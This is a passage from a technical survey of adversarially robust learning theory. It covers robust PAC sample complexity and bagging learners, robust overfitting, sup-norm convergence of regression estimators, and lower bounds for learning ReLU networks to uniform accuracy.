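For every proper learner, there is a distribution of this kind on which the learner's robust risk exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. Montasser and colleagues combined such classes for every $m$ into a single class, still of VC dimension 1, for which no sample size is enough.

An improper learner can easily solve the problem by taking the majority vote of any three different hypotheses that fit the examples robustly. No two of them share an error point, so at most one outputs $-1$ at any given input, and the vote is $+1$ everywhere. That function is perfectly robust, but it isn't in the class, because every member errs near $m$ inputs.

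The construction needs very large perturbation sets, because the number of error points in each ball must grow exponentially with $m$. On digital images these sets are finite. If an attacker may change each of the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image by up to 8 brightness levels, there are at most $17^{3072}$ perturbed images. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) cites a bound for attackers with $k$ options that follows from uniform convergence. It requires a sample size of about $d\log k/\varepsilon$, up to smaller factors, where $d$ is the ordinary VC dimension. For these images, the natural logarithm of $k$ is about 8,700. Uniform convergence of the robust loss therefore holds for digital images when $d$ is finite, but the guaranteed sample size is thousands of times larger than without an attacker.

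### From boosting to bagging

Montasser and colleagues also proved that every class with finite VC dimension has an improper robust learner, whatever the perturbation sets. Their learner uses boosting. It repeatedly trains hypotheses on small subsamples, giving more weight to perturbed inputs that earlier hypotheses got wrong, and combines the hypotheses by majority vote.

The drawback was that the sample size grows like $d \cdot d^*$, where $d^*$ is the dual VC dimension, the largest number of hypotheses for which every combination of outputs occurs on some input. It can be as large as $2^{d+1}-1$, which is 2,047 for $d = 10$. Montasser and colleagues asked whether a sample size proportional to $d$ could be enough.

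The answer, from 2026, is yes. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, showed that if some hypothesis in the class has zero robust risk, a sample of the order of

$$\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

is enough for a robust risk of at most $\varepsilon$. If no hypothesis is perfectly robust, the order is $(d + \log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ for coming within $\varepsilon$ of the best robust risk in the class. Both statements hold for every perturbation set and every data distribution. No learner can improve on these rates by more than a constant factor in general, because an attacker who can't change the input at all is a special case, and ordinary learning already needs this many examples.

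Montasser had published the rate for the perfectly robust case slightly earlier, in August 2026, with a different algorithm and proof. Hanneke and Shaeiri credit this work and say they reached their results independently. They also disclose that the main technical ideas came from working back and forth with two AI models, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Pro and Fable 5. Their proof for the perfectly robust case is short enough to check by hand.

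Both algorithms are forms of bagging, which trains many hypotheses on random parts of the sample and lets them vote. In the version that Hanneke and Shaeiri call binomial bagging, each part keeps every example with probability one half. The exact version works as follows:

1. For every subset of the $m$ training examples, find a hypothesis in the class with the lowest robust training error on that subset.
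2. At a given input, collect the outputs of all $2^m$ hypotheses.
3. Output the majority label.

A majority vote can succeed where each hypothesis fails because the attacker must fool most of the voters with the same perturbation. A single hypothesis may err somewhere in the ball around almost every input, as in the class of VC dimension 1. But if voters trained on different subsamples err at different points, only a small share of them misclassify any given perturbed input. Montasser proved that for a typical test input, the share of wrong voters is small even at the worst perturbation, although the probability that a single voter errs on some perturbation need not go to zero.

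### The leave-one-out proof

In their proof, Hanneke and Shaeiri start with a fixed sample of $m$ examples that some hypothesis in the class fits robustly. They remove one example, run binomial bagging on the rest, and check whether the resulting vote has a robust loss of 1 on the removed example. They do this for each example in turn and let $q$ be the number of times the loss is 1. They claim that $q \leq 60d$, however large $m$ is.

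1. For each failure $i$, choose a perturbed input $z_i$ at which the vote is wrong. At least half of the subsets that omit example $i$ then lead to a hypothesis that errs at $z_i$. Half of all subsets omit $i$, so at least a quarter of all subsets lead to an error at $z_i$.
2. The average subset therefore leads to errors at a quarter or more of the $q$ points. For this average to be possible, at least one subset in 16 must lead to errors at $q/5$ or more of them.
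3. A class of VC dimension $d$ can produce at most $(eq/d)^d$ different patterns of errors on $q$ points when $q \geq d$. So at least one pattern, with $q/5$ or more errors, must come from at least $2^m / \big(16\,(eq/d)^d\big)$ different subsets.
4. If a subset contains example $i$, its hypothesis fits that example robustly and is right at $z_i$. So every subset that leads to this pattern must omit the same $q/5$ or more examples. At most $2^{m - q/5}$ subsets do so.
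5. Together, steps 3 and 4 give $2^{q/5} \leq 16\,(eq/d)^d$. The left side grows exponentially in $q$ and the right side only like a power of $q$, so $q$ can't be large. At $q = 60d$ the left side is $4096^d$ and the right side is about $16 \times 163^d$, which is already smaller.

Once the points $z_i$ are fixed, the proof uses only ordinary errors at those points, and the ordinary VC dimension limits how many patterns these errors can form. The proof therefore doesn't require the robust loss to converge uniformly.

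We can turn this into a bound on robust risk by drawing $m+1$ examples at random, training on $m$ of them and testing on the last. Since the order of the examples doesn't matter, the test example is no more likely to be a failure than any other. At most $60d$ of the $m+1$ examples are failures, so the expected robust risk is at most $60d/(m+1)$, or about $60d/m$.

For a target of 0.01, this requires about 60,000 examples when $d = 10$ and about 60 billion when $d = 10$ million. Solving the inequality in step 5 more exactly lowers these figures to about 35,000 and 32 billion.

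These are bounds on the average over training samples. To get a guarantee that holds with high probability, Hanneke and Shaeiri train a separate voting classifier on each of many prefixes of the sample, from about the first quarter to all but the last example, and combine the classifiers' predictions by another vote.

If no hypothesis in the class is perfectly robust, a majority vote is too crude, because its robust risk can be twice the average robust risk of its members. Hanneke and Shaeiri then keep the share of voters that output $+1$ as a score and use held-out examples to choose the threshold. If the best robust risk in the class is $R^*$, the excess over $R^*$ is at most a constant times

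$$\sqrt{\frac{R^*\,(d+\log(1/\delta))}{m}} + \frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{m}.$$

The first term vanishes when $R^* = 0$, which gives back the faster rate.

### What the rates imply for neural networks

The theorem applies to any class of neural networks with finite VC dimension, but its bound is informative only with very many training examples. The VC dimension of a ReLU network is at least roughly proportional to its number of weights, so a VC dimension of 10 million is modest for an image classifier. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, the bound $60d/m$ is below 1 only if $d$ is at most 833, which is too small even for a linear classifier on these images. So the theorem guarantees nothing for a neural network image classifier at realistic sample sizes, much like bounds on ordinary risk based on the number of weights.

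Bounds based on the size of the weights don't obviously avoid this problem. *Does Order Matter* (2026) cites a result that bounds for robust generalisation must depend on the dimension unless one assumes additional structure.

The learner must also minimise the robust training error exactly. Adversarial training only approximates this minimum, because an attack may miss errors near a training image and gradient descent may not find the best weights. Step 4 of the proof then fails. A network trained on a subset that contains example $i$ may still be wrong at $z_i$, so its errors no longer show which examples the subset omitted.

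Finally, a low guaranteed robust risk requires a robust hypothesis in the class. On the image datasets that Yang and colleagues measured, some continuous function is robust on the training images, and a large enough network can approximate it. But a larger network also has a larger $d$, so it needs more examples. Nobody knows the lowest robust risk that a network of a given size can achieve on natural images.

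The number of training runs is a further obstacle. The exact algorithm needs $2^m$. A random selection of subsets gives nearly the same vote, and Montasser showed that on the order of $d^*$ runs are enough for his version. He also proved that some classes need at least $d^*$ runs, even with unlimited data. With $d = 10$, that can mean 2,047 runs, whereas in ordinary learning a vote among three is enough for the optimal rate. For many natural classes $d^*$ is much smaller than its maximum, and for linear classifiers it is about $d$. But even when $d^*$ is close to $d$, a class with $d = 10$ million could require millions of separately trained networks.

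These results concern the worst case, and far fewer examples may be enough for a particular class and perturbation set. In an extreme example from Montasser and colleagues, an attacker can turn any input into any other. Only the two constant functions are then worth considering, so one example is enough to choose between them, even if the class has infinite VC dimension. Montasser and colleagues also left open whether proper learners fail for any neural network class of practical interest.

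### The extra cost for particular distributions

Hanneke and Shaeiri conclude that robust learning requires no more examples than ordinary learning when the guarantee must cover every distribution. This seems to conflict with *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), in which Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved that robust learning can require far more examples, whatever the algorithm.

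Their main example has two classes with normally distributed inputs. The mean is $\theta$ for label $+1$ and $-\theta$ for label $-1$, and the noise is independent in each of the $n$ coordinates. *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) works through the case of a linear classifier with weights $yx$, where $(x, y)$ is a single training example.

Suppose $n = 10{,}000$, every coordinate of $\theta$ is 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. The margin on a new input then averages about 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so the classifier errs on about 0.005% of new inputs. But each weight is mostly noise, so the absolute values of the weights add up to about 40,700. An attacker who can change each coordinate by 0.5 can lower the margin by half that sum, about 20,300, and fool the classifier on nearly every input.

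Averaging ten training examples leaves the average margin at 10,000 but removes much of the noise from the weights. The same attack then lowers the margin by only about 7,500, and the robust risk is about 0.4%. If the learner knew $\theta$ exactly, the attack would lower the margin by 5,000 and almost never succeed.

In this model, one example can be enough for ordinary accuracy, but robust accuracy generally requires at least on the order of $\sqrt{n}/\log n$ examples. *Robust Alignment* (2026) reports that with too few examples, the expected robust error is at least $(1 - 1/n)/2$, hardly better than guessing.

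The two results are compatible because one concerns the worst distributions and the other concerns easy ones. A linear classifier with $n$ coordinates has VC dimension $n+1$, so the worst distributions require a number of examples proportional to $n$ even without an attacker. The normal distributions require only one example without an attacker and about $\sqrt{n}$ with one, which is still far below $n$. So an attacker does not increase the number of examples needed for a guarantee over all distributions, but can increase the number needed on an easy distribution by a large factor.

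The number of extra examples that robust learning needs can also depend on the learner's hypothesis class. Cullina and colleagues note that for another family of distributions in the same study, with binary inputs, only linear classifiers need more examples.

### Robust overfitting

Schmidt and colleagues also found a gap between ordinary and robust generalisation on standard image datasets, and suggested that the greater need for data partly explains why robust classifiers are hard to train. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, then examined how the gap develops during training. Networks can usually train for a long time without much increase in ordinary test error. In adversarial training, however, overfitting greatly harmed robust test performance. They saw this on SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, both for attacks that limited the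 change to each pixel and for attacks that limited the Euclidean length of the change.

The effect, called robust overfitting, often appears suddenly. *Robust Alignment* describes a sharp drop in robustness at certain points in training, such as after the first reduction in the learning rate. The drop leaves a large gap between robust accuracy on training images and on test images.

Rice and colleagues found that adversarial training with early stopping matched the gains of nearly all the more recent algorithms. None of the other remedies they tried, including regularisation and data augmentation, did significantly better on its own. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still calls robust overfitting a central failure mode of adversarial training and describes early stopping and weight averaging as partial remedies.

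Robust overfitting is direct evidence that low robust training error doesn't guarantee low robust risk for networks at current sample sizes, but it doesn't show why. The hypothesis class may be too large for the sample, in which case more data would close the gap between training error and risk. Or training may resemble the proper learners in the 2019 construction, which fit every training example robustly and still err near inputs they haven't seen. A gap measured at a single sample size is consistent with both explanations.

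Robust overfitting is also not inevitable. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* analyses a simplified two-layer transformer in which the robust training loss can go to zero while the robust test error stays small. This requires a suitable relation between the data's signal strength and the attack size, and it fails when the attack is too large.

Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest combining adversarially trained networks with a method like binomial bagging to test whether this reduces robust overfitting. The 2019 construction gives some reason for hope, since a vote of three hypotheses removes every error there. But the vote works because no two of those hypotheses err at the same point. Adversarial examples made for one network often fool others, and if networks trained on different subsamples make the same error, a vote among them will make it too.

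## Regression estimators that converge at every input

Uniform convergence of the robust loss can make adversarial examples rare, whereas sup-norm convergence controls the error at every input. Statisticians have proved sup-norm convergence for many estimators, mostly in regression, where the learner estimates a real-valued function from noisy measurements

$$Y_i = f(X_i) + \xi_i, \qquad i = 1, \dots, n.$$

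Here $f$ is the target and the noise $\xi_i$ averages to zero. The proofs usually assume that the inputs have a density on the cube $[0,1]^d$ that is bounded away from zero, so that every part of the cube eventually receives data. They also usually assume that the target has some smoothness $\beta$. With $\beta = 1$ its slope is bounded, and with larger $\beta$ its higher derivatives are bounded too. With $\beta$ below 1, moving the input by $r$ changes the target by at most a constant times $r^\beta$.

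### How many samples uniform accuracy takes

Peng and Yang (2025), in *Minimax rates of convergence for nonparametric regression under adversarial attacks*, build on a 1982 theorem by Charles Stone. It gives the smallest sup-norm error that any estimator can guarantee for all targets of smoothness $\beta$, which is of the order

$$\left(\frac{\log n}{n}\right)^{\beta/(2\beta+d)}.$$

The best rate for the root-mean-square error is the same but without the logarithm. So in theory, accuracy at every input requires only slightly more data than accuracy on average.

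Both need many samples in high dimension. Suppose the target changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the inputs have 10 coordinates, each between 0 and 1. To estimate the target to within about 0.1, we can average the measurements in a small cube with sides of 0.1, where the target hardly changes. Averaging 100 measurements reduces the noise to 0.1. There are $10^{10}$ such cubes, so we need about $10^{12}$ samples.

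A smoother target allows larger cubes because a polynomial can approximate it closely across each one. An error of 0.1 requires $10^{2 + d/\beta}$ samples, ignoring constants and the logarithm.

| Smoothness $\beta$ | Dimension $d$ | Samples for an error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | $10^{12}$ |
| 2 | 10 | $10^{7}$ |
| 5 | 10 | $10^{4}$ |
| 1 | 3 | $10^{5}$ |
| 1 | 20 | $10^{22}$ |
| 1 | 3,072 | $10^{3074}$ |

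Including the logarithmic factor raises the first figure to about $3 \times 10^{13}$. These figures are worst cases over all smooth targets, and targets that are themselves neural networks need separate lower bounds.

The last row has the dimension of CIFAR-10 images. If the images of one class vary along only 10 to 20 dimensions, as Salvatore and colleagues estimate, the exponent falls from 3,074 to between 12 and 22. Imaizumi (2023), in *Sup-Norm Convergence of Deep Neural Network Estimator for Nonparametric Regression*, cites several proofs that networks can benefit from low-dimensional data in this way. But low-dimensional data don't determine the target function in most of the directions in which an attacker can change an image.

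### Why least squares is hard to control

A least-squares network minimises the average of $(Y_i - g(X_i))^2$ over all functions $g$ that the network can represent. Researchers have proved good convergence rates for its average error, but Imaizumi wrote in 2023 that nobody had shown the sup-norm error of network estimators converges.

Classical estimators based on kernels, splines or wavelets are weighted sums of simple functions. If these functions are fixed and the learned weights are accurate enough, the sum is accurate at every input. A deep network also learns the functions it combines, so the classical proofs don't apply.

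The squared loss also leaves room for narrow spikes between the training inputs, because it depends only on the network's values at those inputs.

One way to rule out spikes is to limit the slope. Suppose that the difference between the learned function and the target changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, and that it reaches $e$ somewhere. It then stays above $e/2$ up to a distance of $e/2L$. If the inputs are evenly spread and we measure distance by the largest change in any coordinate, the average squared error is at least

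$$\frac{e^2}{4}\left(\frac{e}{2L}\right)^d.$$

So if the average error goes to zero while $L$ stays fixed, the sup-norm error must too. In high dimension this guarantee is very weak. With $d = 10$ and $L = 1$, it rules out a sup-norm error of 0.1 only once the root-mean-square error is below about $1.6 \times 10^{-8}$.

Bounds on higher derivatives give stronger guarantees. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality in Uniform Convergence of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) uses inequalities of this kind to derive uniform rates for several types of regression, including least squares. The networks use smooth activation functions such as GELU instead of ReLU, which has a kink at zero. The results also assume a smoothness bound on every function the learner may output, which ordinary training doesn't enforce.

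Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Deep Nonparametric Regression with Uniformly Bounded Lipschitz Constants*, add a penalty to the least-squares loss of ReLU networks. The resulting estimator converges at the optimal rate, up to a logarithmic factor, while its slope stays below a fixed bound as the sample grows. Limiting the slope is harder for networks that fit their data exactly. Peng and Yang's paper on interpolation cites results showing that, under certain conditions on the inputs, a two-layer network can fit its data exactly with a bounded slope only if it is overparameterised.

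### The bias of ordinary adversarial training

Imaizumi took a different route to sup-norm convergence, through adversarial training. For regression, the ordinary version minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\ \max_{x' \text{ within } h \text{ of } X_i} \big(Y_i - g(x')\big)^2.$$

The loss compares the value of $g$ at the perturbed input $x'$ with the measurement at the original input $X_i$. If the target changes between the two inputs, the loss penalises $g$ for matching the target at $x'$.

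Imaizumi proved by example that the resulting estimator can be inconsistent. The input takes two values, which differ only in their first coordinate, 0.3 or 0.7. The target is $-1$ at one and $+1$ at the other. Because $h$ is 0.5, the attacker can move either input onto the other. If the learned function equals $c$ at 0.3, the attacker can make the learner predict $c$ for every example. The loss is therefore at least the average of $(Y_i - c)^2$, which is smallest when $c$ is the mean of all the measurements. The same bound holds for the function's value at 0.7. A constant function equal to that mean attains the minimum, so the minimiser predicts the mean at both inputs. Its average squared error is at least 1, however large the sample.

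That example is extreme because the perturbation is larger than the distance between the two inputs, but a similar bias appears in milder settings. Suppose the target is $f(x) = x$ on $[0,1]$, the inputs are evenly spread, the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 0.1, and $h = 0.1$. A line with slope 0.9 then has a lower expected loss than the true line, because it changes less within each ball. A network that can represent the flatter line won't converge to the true one, even with unlimited data.

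In classification with well-separated classes, this particular problem doesn't arise because the correct label is the same throughout the ball.

### The corrected loss and its theorem

Imaizumi's correction replaces the measurement $Y_i$ with a preliminary estimate $\hat Y(x')$ of the target at the perturbed input:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\ \max_{x' \text{ within } h \text{ of } X_i} \big(\hat Y(x') - g(x')\big)^2.$$

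If the preliminary estimate $\hat Y$ were exactly right, the target would have zero loss. This estimate can come from the same data, for example by averaging the nearest measurements or fitting splines.

Let $N$ be the network's width times its depth, and let $\zeta_n^2$ bound the expected squared sup-norm error of $\hat Y$. If the target has smoothness $\beta$ and the input density is bounded away from zero on the whole cube, the theorem states that

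$$\mathbb{E}\,\sup_x |\hat f(x) - f(x)|^2 \;\leq\; C\,h^{-d}\left(\frac{N^2 \log N \log n}{n} + N^{-4\beta/d} + h^{-d}\zeta_n^2\right)$$

for large enough $n$, where $\hat f$ is the learned function. The first term is the cost of choosing among many functions, which grows with the network. The second is the error of the best available network, which shrinks as the network grows. Balancing them gives an $N$ of the order of $n^{d/(4\beta+2d)}$, or about 100,000 for $10^{12}$ samples when $\beta = 1$ and $d = 10$. If $\hat Y$ converges at the optimal rate, the network does too, up to logarithmic factors.

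Like Morris and Murray's proof for classifiers, the proof uses the fact that an attacker can move every nearby input onto an isolated error. The probability of drawing an input within $h$ of the input with the largest error is at least a constant times $h^d$, so the average error under attack is at least that fraction of the largest error. If the average error under attack is small, the largest error must therefore be small too.

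The radius $h$ is a setting of the training method and stays fixed as the sample grows, so the factors $h^{-d}$ don't change the rate, but they can make the bound useless in practice. With $h = 1/8$, the factor on $\zeta_n^2$ is 64 in one dimension and about $4 \times 10^{12}$ in seven. With $h = 8/255$ and the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, even $h^{-d}$ is more than $10^{4600}$.

A more basic limitation is that $\hat Y$ must already converge in sup norm. The theorem guarantees the optimal rate for the network only if this preliminary estimator also reaches it, in which case one could use the estimator directly. The theorem therefore shows that a network can converge uniformly with the help of a classical method that already does, but not that it can do so on its own.

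The theorem also covers only exact global minimisers of Imaizumi's corrected loss, which training in practice only approximates. *On the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized deep neural network regression* (Kohler, 2025) does cover training. It shows that when gradient descent learns all the weights of a network with far more weights than data points, the estimator reaches a nearly optimal rate, but for the average squared error rather than the sup-norm error.

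Imaizumi extended the theorem to other losses, which help when the noise is occasionally very large, but the guaranteed rate is slower. For the absolute loss with $\beta = 1$ and $d = 10$, reaching an error of 0.1 would take about $10^{22}$ samples instead of $10^{12}$. Another extension covers targets that are smoother in some places than others, provided they are smooth enough to have no jumps.

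### What the simulations measured

The simulations used three known targets, with 1, 2 and 7 input dimensions, and between 400 and 1,600 samples. Imaizumi trained small ReLU networks of width 40 by least squares, ordinary adversarial training and corrected adversarial training. The preliminary estimate was the average of the three nearest measurements.

With corrected training, the sup-norm error fell steadily in nearly all cases as the sample grew. With least squares it generally fell more slowly or not at all. Whether ordinary adversarial training did as well as the corrected version depended on the target.

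These results favour the corrected loss, but they don't test the theorem closely. The theorem requires a preliminary estimate that converges, and an average of three measurements does not converge. At the highest noise level, with a standard deviation of 1, the average has a standard deviation of 0.58 however large the sample. Imaizumi also didn't report the preliminary estimator's own error, which would have shown whether the network improved on it. The measured sup-norm error was the largest error at 10,000 random inputs. In seven dimensions, that is about one input per cube with sides of 0.27, so the search could easily have missed narrow spikes.

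### The target's own sensitivity

Imaizumi measured the error on unperturbed inputs. In *Minimax rates*, Peng and Yang asked how small the error can be when an attacker perturbs the input before the learner makes its prediction. They measure the loss as

$$\sup_x\ \sup_{x' \text{ within } r \text{ of } x} |\hat f(x') - f(x)|,$$

so the learner sees $x'$ but must predict the target at $x$.

Suppose first that the learner is given $f$ exactly. The perturbed input $x'$ still doesn't determine the input $x$ that the attacker started from, so $f(x)$ could be any value that $f$ takes within $r$ of $x'$. The best prediction is the midpoint between the largest and smallest of these values, and the error can be as much as half the difference between them. No learner can guarantee a loss below $\Delta$, the largest such half-difference over all inputs.

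When $f$ is unknown, Peng and Yang use a plug-in estimator:

1. Estimate the target from the data with a method that has the best possible sup-norm error.
2. At each input $x'$, find the largest and smallest values of this estimate within $r$ of $x'$, and predict the midpoint.

If the estimate in step 1 is within $e$ of the target everywhere, its largest and smallest values are within $e$ of the target's, and so is the midpoint. The loss is therefore at most $e + \Delta$. In the other direction, the attacker can always leave the input alone, so the best achievable error is never below the ordinary sup-norm error. Together, these bounds give the two-term rate

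$$\text{best error under attack} \;\asymp\; \text{best ordinary sup-norm error} \;+\; \text{largest } \Delta \text{ in the class of targets}.$$

The symbol $\asymp$ means "equal up to constant factors". Here, the left side is at least half the right side and at most equal to it.

More data shrinks only the first term. If the target is a line with slope 2 and the attacker can move the input by 0.05, $\Delta$ is 0.1 even for a learner that has converged perfectly. If the target jumps from $-1$ to $+1$, $\Delta$ is 1 for even the smallest attack that can cross the jump.

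For targets of smoothness $\beta$, the second term is of order $r^{\min(1,\beta)}$. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, with $\beta = 1$ and $d = 10$, an attack of size 0.03 adds more error than the learner's own only after about $2 \times 10^{18}$ samples. The second term also depends on the direction of the attack. If the target has smoothness 1 in one direction and 1/2 in another, an attack of size 0.01 can change it by about 0.01 in the first direction and about 0.1 in the second.

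The midpoint step improves only the constant. Without it, the loss of a uniformly accurate estimate is at most

$$|\hat f(x') - f(x')| + |f(x') - f(x)| \;\leq\; e + 2\Delta.$$

An estimator that converges uniformly at the best rate therefore also reaches the best rate under attack, without further defence. This result is the closest to what Barati and colleagues hoped for, although the target function itself can still be sensitive to small changes in the input.

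The constant can still matter in practice. In one simulation with two input dimensions and 200 samples, the plug-in step lowered the measured error under attack by about 19%, while a ridge penalty, which shrinks the estimated slopes, lowered it by less than 1%. But the plug-in estimator requires knowing which perturbations are possible. It also requires finding the largest and smallest values within a ball, which is easy in two dimensions but hard for a network with thousands of inputs.

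### Average error and unknown attacks

Peng and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, average the largest error within the attacker's reach over random inputs, as in their later work on interpolation. For any smoothness $\beta$ and any power $q \geq 1$ of the error, the best rate is

$$r^{q\min(1,\beta)} + n^{-q\beta/(2\beta+d)}.$$

The two terms are the same as before except for the power and the missing logarithm.

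Peng and Yang note that average convergence is not enough even against an attack of size $e^{-n}$, because an estimator can keep large errors at about $e^n$ equally spaced points without raising its average error. The learner's largest error within the attack's radius of a typical input must also be small, a condition stronger than average convergence but weaker than sup-norm convergence.

Their estimator divides the cube into cells and fits a single polynomial in each, using the data in and around the cell. Its prediction therefore can't have isolated spikes within a cell, as a network's can. When the attack is small, the cells have the usual width for the sample size and the function's smoothness. When it is large, their width grows in proportion to the attack's size $r$.

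This version requires $\beta$ and $r$, which are rarely known in practice. A second version uses Oleg Lepski's technique to choose the width of the fitting region from the data, separately in each part of the cube. It picks the widest region whose fit agrees, up to noise, with the fits on all narrower ones. This estimator needs neither $\beta$ nor $r$, and it reaches the best sup-norm rate under attack and the best average rates up to a logarithmic factor. It does not depend on the attack size because, when an attack shifts the input, an accurate estimate of the target changes little more than the target itself does.

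These estimators are local polynomials, not networks. Peng and Yang leave open whether adversarial training can reach the same rates.

### What carries over to classification

One can apply these results to labels of $-1$ and $+1$ by treating the labels as noisy measurements of the average label at each input. If 95% of the labels at an input are $+1$, the average there is 0.9. The noise then depends on the input. Imaizumi's theorem doesn't allow this, but the results in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression* do. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality* also derives uniform rates for logistic regression, which estimates the logarithm of the odds between the two labels.

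The margin argument for sup-norm closeness applies to classifiers built from such estimates. Classification is easier than regression here because changes in the target score are harmless unless they bring it too close to zero. The second term in Peng and Yang's rate therefore matters only for inputs that an attacker can move close to the true boundary.

The error also only has to be smaller than the margin. By the rough count with cubes, an error of 0.5 in ten dimensions takes about 4,000 samples if the target's slope is at most 1. But classes that lie close together need a steeper score. The closest differently labelled CIFAR-10 training images require a slope of 9.4 for a margin of 1, and with that slope the same count, still in ten dimensions, gives about $2 \times 10^{13}$ samples.

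The assumptions are a poor fit for well-separated classes, such as photographs of cats and trucks. If the data fill the whole cube and every input has a definite label, the classes must touch, so continuous estimates can't converge uniformly to the labels. If there is a gap between the classes, it contains no data and the density assumption fails. The theorems cover classes where the probability of each label changes gradually and inputs near the boundary are truly ambiguous.

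## Why uniform accuracy is hard to establish for neural networks

The sup-norm rates for regression assume that the target is smooth. If we know only that the target is a neural network of a certain size, learning it accurately at every input can take more samples than anyone could collect, as Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022) proved in *Learning ReLU Networks to High Uniform Accuracy Is Intractable*. This holds even though the assumption seems strong, since a limited number of weights determines the whole function.

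### When the target is an unknown network

In their setting, the learner receives exact values of the target at $m$ points of the cube $[0,1]^d$. It may choose the points, let each choice depend on the values seen so far, use randomness and compute for as long as it likes. The possible targets include all ReLU networks with $L$ layers, up to $3d$ units per layer, and weights and biases between $-c$ and $c$. To guarantee an error of at most $\varepsilon$ at every input for every such target, the learner needs at least

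$$m \;\geq\; \left(\frac{c^L\,(3d)^{L-2}}{512\,\varepsilon}\right)^{d}$$

samples. The bound grows exponentially with both the depth $L$ and the input dimension $d$. With 15 inputs, seven layers, $c = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 1/1024$, it is about $10^{160}$, far more than the estimated number of atoms in the universe. If we only want the average squared error to be small, a number of samples polynomial in $d$ is enough.

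Part of that enormous figure comes from the scale of the targets. Networks with these weights can have outputs above ten billion, so an error of 1/1024 is an extremely strict requirement. The theorem also covers networks with more tightly limited weights. If the squared weights in each layer add up to at most $c^2$, and so do the squared biases, the bound becomes

$$m \;\geq\; \left(\frac{c^L}{768\,d\,\varepsilon}\right)^{d}.$$

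For the same $d$, $L$ and $c$, this gives about $5 \times 10^{15}$ samples for an error of 0.001, but less than one sample for an error of 0.1. So for networks with small weights, the theorem leaves open whether a practical number of samples is enough for coarse accuracy.

Berner and colleagues also proved an upper bound for these networks, of about $(\sqrt{d}\,c^L/\varepsilon)^d$ samples. For an error of 0.001, this bound is about $10^{85}$, so the number of samples needed lies between $10^{15}$ and $10^{85}$. They conjecture that neither bound is optimal.

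### Bumps that every sample misses

The proof hides a bump between the samples. Let $\rho(t) = \max(0,t)$ be the ReLU function.

1. The function $\tfrac12\rho(t + 1/M) - \rho(t)$ is zero up to $t = -1/M$, rises to a peak at $t = 0$ and then falls at the same rate. A network can add up one such function for each coordinate, subtract a constant and apply another ReLU. The result is a multiple of
$$\max\Big(0,\ 1 - M\sum_i |x_i - y_i|\Big),$$
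which is 1 at the point $y$ and zero outside a cube of side $2/M$ around it.
2. Further layers make the bump taller. If all $3d$ units in a layer output the same bump, each unit in the next layer can add up these copies with weight $c$. Each extra layer therefore multiplies the height by $3dc$, which is why the bound grows exponentially with depth.
3. Divide the input cube into at least twice as many cells as there are samples. At least half of the cells then contain no sample, and a bump inside an empty cell is zero at every sample.
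4. The learner sees the same values whether the target is the zero function, the bump or the bump upside down. It must therefore respond in the same way to all three. For the bump or its upside-down version, the largest error is at least the bump's height.

Choosing each sample point based on the values seen so far doesn't help, because as long as every value is zero, the learner chooses the same next point as it would for the zero function. Randomness doesn't help much either, because a bump in a randomly chosen cell has at least an even chance of missing every point in any given sample.

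In high dimensions, samples can miss even fairly wide bumps. In one dimension, a million evenly spaced samples on the unit interval miss only bumps narrower than about a millionth. In ten dimensions, dividing each side of the unit cube into five gives 9.8 million cells, so a million samples leave about nine in ten cells empty, and each empty cell can hold a bump 0.2 wide.

With fixed limits on the weights, all these bumps have the same slope, because a narrower bump is proportionally lower. The difficulty is therefore the same as for any class that contains all functions up to a certain slope. The difficulty is greater for deep networks because they can be very steep.

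### Experiments with known targets

To test whether ordinary training runs into this problem, Berner and colleagues generated 40 target networks with random weights for input dimension 1 and another 40 for dimension 3. They then trained other networks to imitate these targets on between 100 and 100,000 random samples, varying the width, batch size and random seed across 8,640 runs.

The largest error was clearly higher than the average error. With one input dimension, the largest error also seemed to stop improving as the number of samples grew. In one run with 100 samples, the largest error was 0.0027 and the average error was 0.00024, because the target had spikes between the samples. In a separate example with 1,000 samples of a smooth but rapidly oscillating curve, the trained network's average error was 0.0028, but its largest error was 0.19, nearly 70 times as much.

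These experiments support the mechanism in the proof, but three dimensions are too few to show its extreme sample sizes. They also measured errors only at random points, so the true largest errors may be higher.

### What networks can represent and what samples reveal

An earlier result concerns targets that networks can approximate well but need not match exactly. Grohs and Voigtlaender (2021), in *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning*, considered functions for which, at every $n$, some network with at most $n$ nonzero weights is within $n^{-\alpha}$ at every input. A large $\alpha$ means that small networks are already very accurate. If the networks have at most $\ell$ layers, with $\ell \geq 3$, and their weights stay below a fixed limit, the best sup-norm error that any learner can guarantee from $m$ samples falls roughly as

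$$m^{-\beta}, \qquad \beta = \frac1d \cdot \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + \lfloor \ell/2 \rfloor}.$$

This example uses $d = 10$, $\ell = 4$ and $\alpha = 2$, and ignores constant factors. A network with 100 weights can be within 0.0001 of the target everywhere, but finding a function that accurate takes about $10^{80}$ samples. About $10^{12}$ samples are enough for a root-mean-square error of 0.0001. In general, $\beta$ never exceeds $1/d$, however large $\alpha$ is, and no positive $\beta$ is possible if the depth is unlimited.

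Polynomials have no such gap. A polynomial of degree $n$ in $d$ variables has about $n^d$ coefficients, and about that many samples are enough to learn functions to within $n^{-\alpha}$ when such polynomials can approximate them that closely. Grohs and Voigtlaender point out that the convergence rate for classical smoothness classes keeps improving as the functions get smoother, while the rate for the network classes has an upper limit.

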